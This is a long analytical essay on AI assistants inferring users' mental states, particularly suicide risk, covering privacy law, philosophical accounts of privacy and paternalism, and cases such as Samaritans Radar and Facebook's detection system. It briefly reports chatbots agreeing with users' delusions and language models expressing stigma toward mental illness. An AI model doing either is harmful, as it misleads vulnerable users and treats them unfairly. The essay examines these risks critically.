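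The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A European user could argue that flags, scores and reviewers' notes are likewise the user's personal data, although a company may withhold parts whose disclosure would harm other people's rights.

### Why the EU AI Act misses typed text

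The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition. It bans the technology in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classifies the technology as high-risk and requires those who use it to inform the people affected. But the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data comes from measurements of a person's body or behavior, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm, and does not include the words they type.

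The rules therefore depend on how software reaches its estimate. They apply if it detects despair in the sound of a user's voice, but probably not if it transcribes the speech and analyzes only the words. An employer could likewise avoid the ban by using a chatbot to infer workers' moods from their messages, although the GDPR would still apply.

The distinction makes some sense because people can choose their words more easily than they can control their faces or voices, but it makes less sense for software designed to find what people have not said. The man who asks about his dog and his brother has not chosen to reveal a plan, and an inference from those questions could expose him more than a recording of his voice would. Other parts of the AI Act apply to text, including its ban on certain harmful systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation, but they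 do not generally prevent a company from estimating and recording a user's mental state.

### American law

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects information based on who holds it. The law applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle patient data for them. It protects a diagnosis in a psychiatrist's files, but not the copy a patient types into a personal ChatGPT account.

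OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT to healthcare organizations, under contracts that HIPAA requires for handling patient data. OpenAI warns that this version's improved memory feature, which is off by default, is not covered and that staff should not enter patients' information when using it. The same feature can summarize the lives of ordinary users, and HIPAA does not protect those summaries.

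Where HIPAA does not apply, the FTC can still act against companies that deceive or unfairly harm consumers, as it did with BetterHelp. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also gives them a reason to promise little. A company whose policy plainly states that it may keep risk scores for seven years is harder to accuse of deception than one that promises to delete them and does not.

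Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers much of what HIPAA omits. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, explicitly including health information that an algorithm infers from non-health data. An estimate that the man with the plan is suicidal would qualify, even if software derived it only from his questions about rehoming a dog and writing to his brother.

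The Act requires a company to get consent before collecting health data, unless it needs the data to provide something the person has asked for. Sharing the data generally requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorization. People can ask for access to their data and have it deleted, including from archives. This gives Washington residents a stronger claim to see or erase a safety summary than OpenAI's own settings do. The state attorney general can sue, and so can individuals who show an injury to their business or property.

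It is less clear whether a company needs consent to look for signs of suicide risk. The Act's exceptions cover security incidents, fraud and illegal activity, among other things, but do not mention preventing suicide. New York's AI companion law requires companies to detect suicide risk. A company subject to both laws could argue that noticing a crisis is a necessary part of the service its users requested. That argument is stronger for a companionship app than for an assistant asked to fix a spreadsheet.

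## Privacy, self-censorship and stigma

Suppose an assistant's software classifies the bereaved woman as possibly suicidal, then deletes the result a second later without acting on it. Nobody has read her words, and the assistant's reply is unchanged. Whether this wrongs her depends on what the right to privacy protects, which philosophers and lawyers dispute.

### Three accounts of privacy

One tradition treats privacy as control over information about oneself. In the best-known version, *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American legal scholar Alan Westin defines privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. Mainz's *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022) contrasts control theorists with access theorists, who often hold that a violation also requires someone to actually access the person's private matters.

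The woman chose to type that she would rather not wake up, but she did not choose to have software estimate her suicide risk, and she could not see or correct the estimate. On the control account, she therefore lost some privacy, if only for a second, whereas on the access account she would lose none until a reviewer opened the conversation.

But people draw conclusions about each other all the time. If the woman's sister notices that she has stopped eating and concludes that she is depressed, the sister has not violated her privacy. Control theorists therefore refer to "the right kind of control", but this phrase doesn't specify which conclusions a person may object to.

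The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from, a standard she calls contextual integrity. She developed it in a 2004 article and later in the book *Privacy in Context*. She describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about panic attacks in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed.

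The table applies this to an estimate that the bereaved woman may be suicidal.

| Where the estimate goes | What differs from her original message |
|---|---|
| The chat model, which answers more gently | Very little |
| Software that shows a helpline number | The purpose is slightly wider |
| A company reviewer | A stranger receives it, perhaps without her knowledge |
| Her sister, through Trusted Contact | The recipient is new, but she agreed to the terms |
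| An advertising system | Both the recipient and the purpose are new |

Contextual integrity is hardest to apply where norms are unsettled, and people do not agree on whether an assistant is more like a therapist, a diary or a search engine. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, note that many users believe laws such as HIPAA protect their chats, although these laws mostly do not. If privacy depended only on expectations, a company could weaken it by announcing often enough that it reads everything. Nissenbaum avoids this problem by also considering whether a flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. One purpose of confiding in an assistant is to say what feels impossible to say elsewhere, so it matters a great deal whether detecting users' mental states makes them stop confiding.

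In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law gives people some control over what data companies collect about them but very little over how companies evaluate it. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them.

Their remedy would cover "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and also predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

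- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterward.

The woman's own statement about not waking up seems an acceptable basis for estimating her risk, and the estimate is clearly relevant to whether to show her a helpline number. Whether the estimate is reliable enough depends on the response, as explained earlier. Her habit of typing at 3 a.m. might be a worse basis, even if it helped predict risk, because she did not offer it as information about her mood.

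Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that such a right would have to be balanced against trade secrets and the freedom to run a business. They wrote before the EU court rulings of 2022 to 2024 described earlier. Those rulings strengthened the case for treating a guess about someone's health as sensitive data, but they were not about whether the guess is good enough to use.

### Whether typing the words gives up the right

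A company could answer the woman's complaint by pointing out that she typed the words herself. Mainz gives this answer a careful philosophical defense. According to Mainz's Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In Mainz's example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have kidneys that don't work properly, so he infers that Smith does too. Smith doesn't realize Tom can infer this and doesn't want him to know it. Mainz thinks Tom has still not violated Smith's privacy, because Smith disclosed the first fact freely, Tom learned the second from a book, and combining them is only thinking. If each step is legitimate, it is hard to see how the conclusion could be illegitimate. Anyone who denies this has to accept that merely having a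 thought can violate someone's rights.

Mainz extends the principle to software with the case of a man who bores his neighbor, a data scientist, with details about his pickup truck. The neighbor uses those details to predict how the man votes. By the same reasoning, the man with a plan could not complain on privacy grounds if an assistant connected his questions about his dog and his brother.

The best reply is to accept the principle but doubt that companies meet its condition. Mainz concedes that if Tom had asked about dialysis to learn about Smith's kidneys, knowing that Smith did not see the connection, he might have obtained the information by deception. The principle would then not apply. An assistant invites people to keep talking, and its maker knows much better than they do what their words can reveal. A company is like the honest Tom if it clearly explains its detection before people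 confide in the assistant, but mentioning it only in a long policy is closer to what Tom does when he asks leading questions.

The dialysis case is also unusually favorable to Mainz, because the conclusion follows almost with certainty. Mainz argues that someone who waives privacy over a fact also waives it over whatever can be inferred from that fact, whether or not the inference is strictly logical. But part of the support for this comes from logical entailment, whereas rehoming a dog makes suicidal intent only slightly more likely. Mainz sets aside mistaken inferences and doubts that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy. Even if that is right, mistakenly flagging someone could still wrong them as a false rumor does.

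The principle also covers only drawing an inference. The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, whose view Mainz opposes, think that taking and spreading information inferred from what people have made public can violate their privacy. One could agree with Mainz about the software's estimate and still think, in line with Rumbold and Wilson's view, that sending it to the woman's employer violates her privacy.

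### Whether software can invade privacy

Another defense of detection is that software is not a person. In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner defended intelligence agencies' use of computers to sift private data, because a computer is not sentient and the sifting keeps most of the data from being read by any person. Spam filters process intimate emails every day, and few people feel watched by them. If a classifier clears the bereaved woman's message, it may even spare her from having a person read it.

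Inferring a user's mental state is comparable to filtering spam only if the consequences are equally minor. A crisis classifier is meant to trigger a response, which may be a reviewer reading months of conversation. A company can also keep the classifier's score for years, during which a court or a thief might obtain it, whereas one person's thought about another's health leaves no searchable record. And a person who knows that software may report her can feel watched even if nobody ever reads her conversations.

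An estimate that disappears after a second does the woman little wrong, if any. Her complaint is stronger if the company stores the estimate or acts on it, and stronger still if she had no reason to expect it.

Users also seem to care about what companies keep after a conversation. Kwesi and colleagues surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each read descriptions of four of the nine privacy controls that the researchers had found in real apps, and rated how each control would affect their willingness to use a chatbot for emotional support. Participants rated the options to delete a conversation or an account highest, above opting out of training or keeping all processing on their own device. But they often doubted that deletion would also remove the inferences a company had drawn from their conversations.

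### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans launched an app called Radar on October 29, 2014. People who signed up received an email whenever someone they followed on Twitter wrote a phrase such as "help me" or "hate myself". The email suggested that the person might be going through a tough time, linked to the tweet and asked whether the recipient was worried. Anyone who answered yes went to a page of advice on offering support. The person who wrote the tweet had not agreed to this and received no notice.

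About 3,000 people had activated Radar within a week. If each of them followed 200 different accounts, the software was scanning the tweets of 600,000 people.

Critics pointed out that a bully or stalker could use the alerts to learn when a target was most vulnerable. People with mental health problems warned that Radar might drive them off Twitter, where they had found supportive friends and often used the phrases it searched for. Samaritans first let people opt out by sending it a direct message, so they had to know about the app and identify themselves to the charity. On November 7, nine days after the launch, Samaritans suspended Radar. It closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

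Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, replied in a letter reproduced in the blog post *ICO* (2015) that organizations must handle even public information fairly. It said people would not reasonably expect certain words to trigger an email about them, and that an alert from a respected charity carries more weight than the original tweet. This was a particular concern because many of the people flagged may not have been in distress. Media reports suggested that only 4% of the alerts were genuine.

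Samaritans also kept more data than it needed to send an email, including every flagged tweet and a count of flags for each person. The charity had spent a year developing Radar with academic linguists, but most of the testers had some connection with the project. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law, though it had received no complaint showing that anyone suffered damage in the nine days.

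The Inference Principle would probably allow Radar's software to draw conclusions from public tweets. It would not settle whether Samaritans could send those conclusions to thousands of followers, which is what most of the protest was about. An assistant company that alerts nobody without the user's agreement avoids Radar's worst fault. But it works with words people wrote in private, so it can't argue, as Samaritans did, that the words were already public.

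### Facebook's system

Facebook announced its own system in November 2017, after testing it in the United States. Software scanned posts, live videos and friends' comments, such as "Are you ok?", for signs that a user might be suicidal, and users could not opt out. Facebook's reviewers looked at the most urgent cases. They could send the user advice and helpline numbers or ask the emergency services to check on the person.

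Facebook said the system had led to more than 100 such checks in a month of testing, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, later put the number at about 3,500 over the first year. Facebook does not appear to have published how many of these people were in danger or what happened to them after the visit, so we can tell from the figures that the system was heavily used, but not whether it worked.

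Facebook did not offer automated detection of suicide risk in the European Union, where the GDPR was about to restrict the use of sensitive data for profiling. Users there could still report a friend's post, and reviewers could respond. In a 2018 summary of their argument, Wachter and Mittelstadt listed Facebook's ability to infer imminent suicide attempts among their examples of potentially troubling inferences.

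Europeans gained some privacy by being excluded from Facebook's suicide detection, but nobody knows whether they also lost any protection. Comparing changes in suicide rates among Facebook users in countries with and without detection would not settle the question, because suicide rates change for many reasons and 3,500 checks spread across the world would be too few to produce a visible difference.

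### What people say they hide

Therapists have long known that clients conceal suicidal thoughts. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) cites a survey of 547 therapy clients in which 31% said they had lied to their therapist about suicidal thoughts and 10% said they had lied about past suicide attempts.

*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) analyzed short essays in which 66 therapy clients explained why they had concealed suicidal thoughts. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were less common reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or they had more control over it. Blanchard found a similar result among 107 clients who had concealed such thoughts, though the two groups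 probably overlap. A quarter of the 107 believed that concealment had slowed their progress in therapy, but most had noticed no effect.

Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018) reports that fear of the consequences is one reason patients may not tell a doctor about suicidal thoughts before an attempt. A similar fear appears in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok videos, which found that 31 of 90 portrayed disclosure as leading to punishment. People who post about concealment are not typical patients, so this figure can't show how common the belief is.

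Many people with suicidal thoughts admit to them but hide how serious they are. One woman interviewed for *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts during pregnancy and after birth, told her therapist about the thoughts but not about her intent and plan. Another played down thoughts of harming herself because she feared being committed to a hospital before anyone tried therapy or medication. A user of an AI assistant could do the same, and the assistant would still detect the subject of suicide but miss the details that distinguish a passing thought from an emergency.

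Uncertainty about being reported may be enough to discourage people from being honest. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* describes a student living away from home who did not know the state's reporting laws and so hesitated to be honest with a university counselor. OpenAI does not appear to report adults to the police for self-harm alone, but users who don't know this may write as if it does.

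Some people turn to assistants because they expect no consequences. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of participants said that they used AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that a hospital stay would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. More participants (53%, including some of the same people) worried that talking to someone would lead to judgment or misunderstanding. If assistants begin to carry the same risks, these users could lose the one place where they speak openly.

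In August 2025, many people learned that OpenAI's staff could review conversations about harming others and refer some to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected reactions from the following days. Some feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse, or that governments would push OpenAI to report more kinds of conversation. A public defender worried about lawyers who use AI to discuss crimes. Al-Sibai also pointed out that the policy seemed to contradict Sam Altman's recent call for ChatGPT conversations to have the privacy people expect from a therapist or lawyer. Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer, thought the policy was a predictable response to the lawsuits and press coverage blaming the company for users' crises.

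These comments show that some people were angry, but not how many users agreed or whether anyone typed less afterward. People in distress may also care less about privacy than commentators do, or may accept a risk they dislike because they badly need to talk. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports that its participants, who had mental health disorders and used chatbots, did not discuss privacy in detail, which surprised the researchers. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people who saw more risks in health chatbots were less willing to disclose personal information to them, but perceived benefits were more strongly associated with willingness.

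All of this evidence comes from people's own accounts of their motives, intentions or opinions, so it can't show how much they would actually hold back from an assistant.

### What changes when people can be identified

Experiments with questionnaires come closer to measuring self-censorship. For *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) surveyed 611 British military personnel in Iraq. They alternately handed out two versions of the same questionnaire, one anonymous and one that asked for the person's name, service number and address. They promised everyone that they would not pass individual answers to commanders or refer anyone for care.

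On the anonymous form, 4.8% of people reported enough symptoms for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1.7% on the named form. For common mental disorders, such as anxiety and depression, the rates were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The PTSD result depends on only 15 people in one group and 5 in the other, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Still, some people seem to have withheld symptoms even though the researchers had promised that their answers would have no consequences.

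The effect may be greater when an answer has consequences. American soldiers returning from war complete a routine health assessment that is not anonymous and can lead to treatment. Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* describes a study in which soldiers were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems, and to say they needed help, when they answered anonymously.

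People may also answer a machine differently from how they answer a person. According to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, nearly 60% of the people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app in one study denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts can change quickly, so some may have felt better by then, but the large gap fits the idea that people confide in software because no one is listening. Other people disclose only to a person. In a study Blanchard cites, 13.8% of clients at a college counseling center denied suicidal thoughts on an intake questionnaire but admitted them to a counselor.

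More privacy doesn't always produce more disclosure. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 324 male veterans to receive a questionnaire with one of three levels of privacy. Disclosure showed no clear pattern across the levels. The share reporting sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% and was highest at the middle level. The researchers suggest that privacy may affect who returns a questionnaire more than how honestly people answer it. All of the men had applied for disability benefits for PTSD, so many had already told a government agency about their symptoms.

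Surveillance can change behavior online too. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics less often after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading about terrorism is different from confiding in a chatbot, but both can feel private until people learn they may be watched.

No published study seems to have measured whether people tell an assistant less once they know it looks for signs of a crisis. A company could test this by comparing conversations from before and after an announcement, or from users who had and had not seen a clear notice. It would have to account for people who stop using the assistant.

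Ordinary accuracy tests would not detect self-censorship. Suppose that 1,500 users in a million are suicidal and mention it, and that the software detects 90% of them, or 1,350. If 500 of them stop mentioning it because they fear the consequences, the software will detect 900 of the remaining 1,000. An audit of the conversations would still show a sensitivity of 90%, but the software would miss 600 of the original 1,500 people instead of 150. The 500 would also lose any comfort they had found in talking about it.

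### What a label does

A flag can affect people's lives by changing how others treat them. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Robert Abelson showed therapists a recorded interview with a man, telling some that he was a job applicant and others that he was a patient. Psychoanalytically trained therapists judged him considerably more disturbed if they thought he was a patient, while the label made little difference to behavior therapists. Reviewers who open a conversation because software flagged it are in a similar position, since they begin with a reason to look for illness. The behavior therapists' results suggest that training can reduce this bias.

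The assistant may also treat a labeled user differently. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that information about a user's mental health can change a model's safety responses. Sometimes this is intended, as when an assistant is more careful with someone who has recently been suicidal. But a user whose memory entry mentions bipolar disorder might get a wary answer to an ordinary question about starting a business.

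Language models can express prejudice about mental illness. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues gave models short descriptions of people with different conditions, then asked survey questions used to measure stigma, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. The models expressed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression, and newer and larger models were not reliably better. Those models are several generations old, and a survey answer may not predict how a model treats someone in conversation. But an assistant that infers psychosis and associates it with danger could respond to a request for help as if the user might be violent.

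A label can also change how people see themselves, but only if they see it, as they would in a banner. This can happen even if nobody else learns of the label. The bereaved woman may have thought of herself as grieving, and a helpline number might make her wonder whether she is ill. That could frighten her or prompt her to get help. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review of earlier research, mentions focus groups in which young people gave labels such as "risk" as a reason for not disclosing suicidal thoughts. For some people, a name for their condition is a relief, particularly if they had blamed themselves for the symptoms. Relief is more likely when the name comes from someone who has listened to them and can explain it.

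People also hide shame, which makes it hard to measure. In the British military survey, 46.6% of those who answered anonymously agreed that others would see them as weak if they sought mental health care, compared with 34.2% of those who gave their names. Varadarajan and colleagues found somewhat more self-stigma among participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year than among other participants. Their survey included questions about the stigma of using AI for support, so part of this may be embarrassment about confiding in a chatbot rather than about being unwell.

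### Whether people believe what a flagged person says

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a listener gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. Her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) deals mainly with race, gender and class. Paul Crichton, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied the idea to psychiatry in 2017, arguing that stereotypes of mentally ill people as irrational or unreliable lead others to dismiss what they say, including what they say about their own illness and treatment.

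Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her partner is tracking her phone. If the assistant has inferred possible paranoia from her earlier chats, it might gently question the belief and suggest that she see a doctor. This would be a good response to a delusion, but it would harm her if her partner really is tracking her. Agreeing with a delusion can be just as serious a mistake, and chatbots have done harm that way too. A safer reply would take the claim seriously without confirming it and help her find out whether it is true.

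A reviewer who knows how often people conceal suicidal thoughts has good reason not to rely completely on a denial such as "I'm fine". This doubt isn't necessarily prejudice, but it becomes unfair when the reviewer lets the flag outweigh everything the person says or treats the denial itself as another symptom.

The bereaved woman could explain that she only meant that mornings are hard. A friend would probably weigh this against her tone and how she has been coping, and might change their mind. A reviewer has only the text, and OpenAI doesn't describe any step where the reviewer asks the user what they meant. If her explanation doesn't count, or she never gets the chance to give one, she can't correct the mistake, even if she understands her own state clearly.

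## When intervening against an adult's wishes is justified

Correctly inferring that someone is in crisis is not enough to justify a company in intervening when that person has asked to be left alone. A surgeon can be certain that a patient will die without an operation and still have to accept the patient's refusal.

### What counts as paternalism

Philosophers use the word paternalism for interfering with people for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets three conditions. An act is paternalistic toward someone if:

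- it interferes with their liberty or autonomy
- they have not consented to it
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them or protect them from harm.

Lying to someone or withholding information they have a right to can count as interference, even without force. Interference can also occur without the person objecting, because someone who doesn't know what is happening hasn't consented to it.

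Sending the police to a suicidal user who has refused help meets all three conditions, but showing a helpline number hardly interferes with anyone. A Trusted Contact alert normally isn't paternalistic, because the user agreed to it beforehand. Anthropic's report about the woman who had allegedly threatened a sheriff's office was meant to protect other people, so it needs a different justification.

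### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument against paternalism. Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. It may advise, instruct and persuade adults for their own good, but do no more.

Mill's best-known example is a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, anyone may seize them and turn them back, because the person does not want to fall into the river. But if the crossing is only risky, others should warn the person and let them decide. Mill makes an exception for children, delirious people, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thinking.

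An assistant is already in conversation with the person, so it usually has time to speak, unlike a passerby who must act at once. Mill's rule would allow it to warn, question and plead. To do more, its maker would have to show that the user's state falls under the exception. Mill also thought the law could require warning labels on dangerous goods. Giving a helpline number is defensible on similar grounds, since it adds information without removing any options.

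Dworkin, in an earlier essay also called *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill. The first is the practical one that people usually know their own interests best and outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. This supports only a presumption against interfering, which good evidence could overcome. The second is that choosing for oneself is part of being a person, even when the choice is unwise.

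Mill allowed an exception to the argument from choice, which otherwise seems to rule out paternalism completely. He thought no one should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because that would give up all their later freedom. Suicide also ends all later choices, but if that were enough to justify force, anyone could forcibly stop any suicide, even one that a dying patient had considered for years. Mill did not go that far, so a defense of crisis intervention needs a reason beyond the loss of future freedom.

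### Soft and hard paternalism

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) distinguishes soft from hard paternalism, a distinction most later writers use. Soft paternalism allows interference with a person's dangerous choice only when the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or when temporary interference is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows overriding a competent adult's informed and voluntary choice.

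Dworkin adapts Mill's example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge to show the difference between soft and hard paternalism. In his version, the person speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold them back to find out whether they know the bridge is unsafe, but would let them go if they know and want to die. A hard paternalist might still stop them.

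Feinberg requires a choice to be more fully voluntary before others have to respect it when the possible harm is more serious, more likely or harder to reverse. If a man spreads cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, nobody may forcibly stop him, since the mistake does him no harm. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, but companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to call the police.

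Most defenses of crisis intervention are soft paternalist, justifying it on the grounds that a crisis impairs a person's judgment or that the wish to die may pass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide, suicidal impulses are often brief, many people who have them are ambivalent and hope that someone will intervene, and depression can make people misjudge probabilities and fixate on present suffering.

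A soft paternalist can therefore claim to protect what the person really wants. *Medical Education (2004)*, an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, similarly argues that temporary involuntary commitment may ultimately increase a patient's freedom.

The philosopher Richard Arneson defends hard paternalism in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. He points out that violations of a right can be large or trivial. For example, the right not to be robbed covers a spare shirt button as well as a house. If an interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous, he considers it fanatical to respect the person's right to choose regardless of the consequences.

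For mild responses, Arneson's position and soft paternalism lead to much the same policy. Both would let an assistant ask one more question after a user has told it to drop the subject. Arneson's argument allows this even if the user is thinking clearly, while soft paternalism allows it to find out whether the user's choice is voluntary. The two positions disagree about a competent person with a settled wish to die. A soft paternalist has to stop intervening once the wish proves voluntary, so soft paternalism depends on having some way to tell whether it is.

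### Whether a crisis shows that someone can't decide

To judge whether intervening is justified, clinicians and courts assess decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. *Suicide risk assessment* lists four components: understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a clear and consistent choice. In many Western jurisdictions, the law presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, as Hawkins and Charland (2008) explain in *Decision-Making Capacity*.

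Depression may weaken these abilities. In *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023) compared 33 depressed patients who had attempted suicide with 27 who had not, and found that this capacity was altered in those who had. This supports the soft defense, but the study was small, and a patient with altered capacity may still have enough to decide.

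Other studies show that a diagnosis does little to establish whether a person can make treatment decisions. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 71% of psychiatric patients had this capacity. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* seems to contradict that figure, reporting that patients lacked capacity in 63.6% of the hospital admissions where clinicians had assessed it, and in 52.6% of those for depression and neurotic disorders.

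The hospital figures probably overstate how many patients lack capacity. Staff recorded an assessment for only 6.5% of admissions for depression and neurotic disorders, and they are more likely to assess patients whose capacity they already doubt. Both sets of figures also come from people receiving psychiatric care. Users who mention suicide to an assistant include many who are less ill, so a considerably smaller share of them could lack capacity.

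A suicidal statement doesn't prove incapacity either. If it did, nobody could ever make a competent choice to die, and the soft defense would turn into a hard one. The encyclopedia's entry on suicide describes a similar problem in psychiatry. Some critics argue that professionals now treat suicidal behavior as a symptom that helps define certain disorders, which makes it hard to test whether illness causes the behavior. Bleak thoughts also aren't always distorted, since someone who feels like a burden may have relatives who treat them as one.

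A person at higher risk of suicide can have more capacity to make decisions than a person at lower risk. The sleepless driver who feels invincible may not appreciate the danger, though he doesn't want to die. Mill's exception for excitement fits him well, and his driving also endangers other people. The bereaved woman understands her situation and can explain what she meant about mornings. A suicide-risk score might rank her above the driver, even though the case for overriding his choice is much stronger.

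*Suicide risk assessment* describes a proposal by the psychiatrists Matthew Large and Christopher Ryan to allow coercion only when a patient lacks decision-making capacity, however high the estimated risk. *Reweighing the Ethical Tradeoffs in the Involuntary Hospitalization of Suicidal Patients* defends the same limit, arguing that doctors have paid too little attention to the harms of coercion and that some suicidal patients do better with treatment that supports their autonomy.

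An assistant is badly placed to apply this standard. A clinician can ask a patient to explain a decision in their own words, notice that they are drunk, talk to the family and come back the next morning. An assistant can ask the same questions and may have months of conversation to compare with the answers. But it can't be sure who is typing or whether they are sober, and a user who wants to avoid intervention can give whatever answers seem safe. AI companies do not appear to have published any test of how well their systems judge capacity.

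### Death is irreversible and delay is cheap

Defenders of intervention can reply that doubt about a person's capacity is enough to justify intervening. Someone wrongly stopped from acting on a competent choice loses some time but can still act later, whereas a confused person dies if others wrongly do nothing. Philosophers sometimes call intervening in such cases "erring on the side of life".

Dworkin asks what rational people would agree to in advance. We all know we could become depressed or frightened enough to make a terrible decision. He thinks it would be prudent to accept an enforced waiting period before suicide, as a kind of insurance, but sees no reason to accept an absolute ban. He imagines a board that would have to meet anyone who was planning suicide, though the person would not need its approval.

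This is a good argument for a delay that is short and does little harm. It doesn't justify holding someone for as long as they remain suicidal, because the purpose is to find out whether the choice is theirs. A conversation takes an evening at most. An involuntary hospital stay can lead to the loss of a job or a home and, in borderline cases like those in Allegheny County, may even raise the risk of death, so intervening could result in death just as doing nothing could.

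The argument also assumes that someone is about to act. Mill's passerby can see the person stepping onto the bridge, but a flag usually means only that the person has talked about suicide. As explained earlier, predicting suicide within a day means wrongly flagging thousands of people for each correct prediction. Delaying one death justifies asking all those people how they are feeling, but it doesn't justify sending police officers to all their homes.

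Michael Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, accepts in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that paternalistic suicide prevention could be justified in principle. But it would have to target people who are likely to attempt suicide, work better than measures they agree to, and make their lives better overall. He argues that many interventions fail at least one of these tests, and that clinicians are therefore wrong to presume that intervention is justified unless someone shows otherwise.

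The evidence is less clear for his second test than for the first. Cholbi cites an analysis of more than 1,100 trials in which the most common treatments did not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths. The follow-up programs described earlier did reduce further attempts among people who had sought treatment, which supports Cholbi's preference for consensual help. But people who accept help may differ from those who refuse it, so the success of voluntary programs doesn't show that compulsion would fail.

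### Judging each response

Dworkin would allow paternalistic laws only if the authorities met a heavy burden of proof and used the least restrictive means available, even if it was expensive or inconvenient. A company has at least as much reason to accept these limits, since nobody elected it. The table applies both limits to the main responses, assuming the user does not want the response.

| Response | How intrusive is it? | Can it be undone? | Does it help? | What milder step is available? |
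|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | Slightly | Yes, the user can ignore it | Not directly tested | None needed |
| Questions about safety | Slightly | Mostly | Some indirect evidence | None needed |
| Switch to another model | Slightly, if the user knows | Yes | Better replies, but unknown effects on safety | Offer the switch |
| Ending the conversation | Moderately | Partly | No evidence | Refuse the dangerous request and keep talking |
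| Human review | Considerably | No | No evidence for review alone | Ask the user what they meant |
| Telling someone the user did not choose | Severely | No | No evidence | Help the user choose someone |
| Police visit | Severely | Not always | No evidence, and reports of harm | A crisis counselor or a chosen contact |

Offering a helpline number needs little justification, since the encyclopedia's entry on suicide treats pleading and recommending counseling as morally unproblematic. Asking questions is even more useful because the answers can help show whether the person's choice is voluntary. An assistant that asks the bereaved woman what she meant does what a soft paternalist should do before intervening more forcefully. It can still become disrespectful if it only repeats a referral she has already refused.

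Human review is harder to justify than it looks because reading a conversation protects the user only if the reviewer can then do something useful. If OpenAI reviewed the conversations of a suicidal adult without Trusted Contact, that person would lose privacy and the reviewer would have few ways to help. A company that wants to review such conversations should first explain what its reviewers could do.

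Telling a relative whom the user never chose to confide in is worse. The company doesn't know whether a sister is kind or whether a husband caused the crisis, and it can't undo the disclosure.

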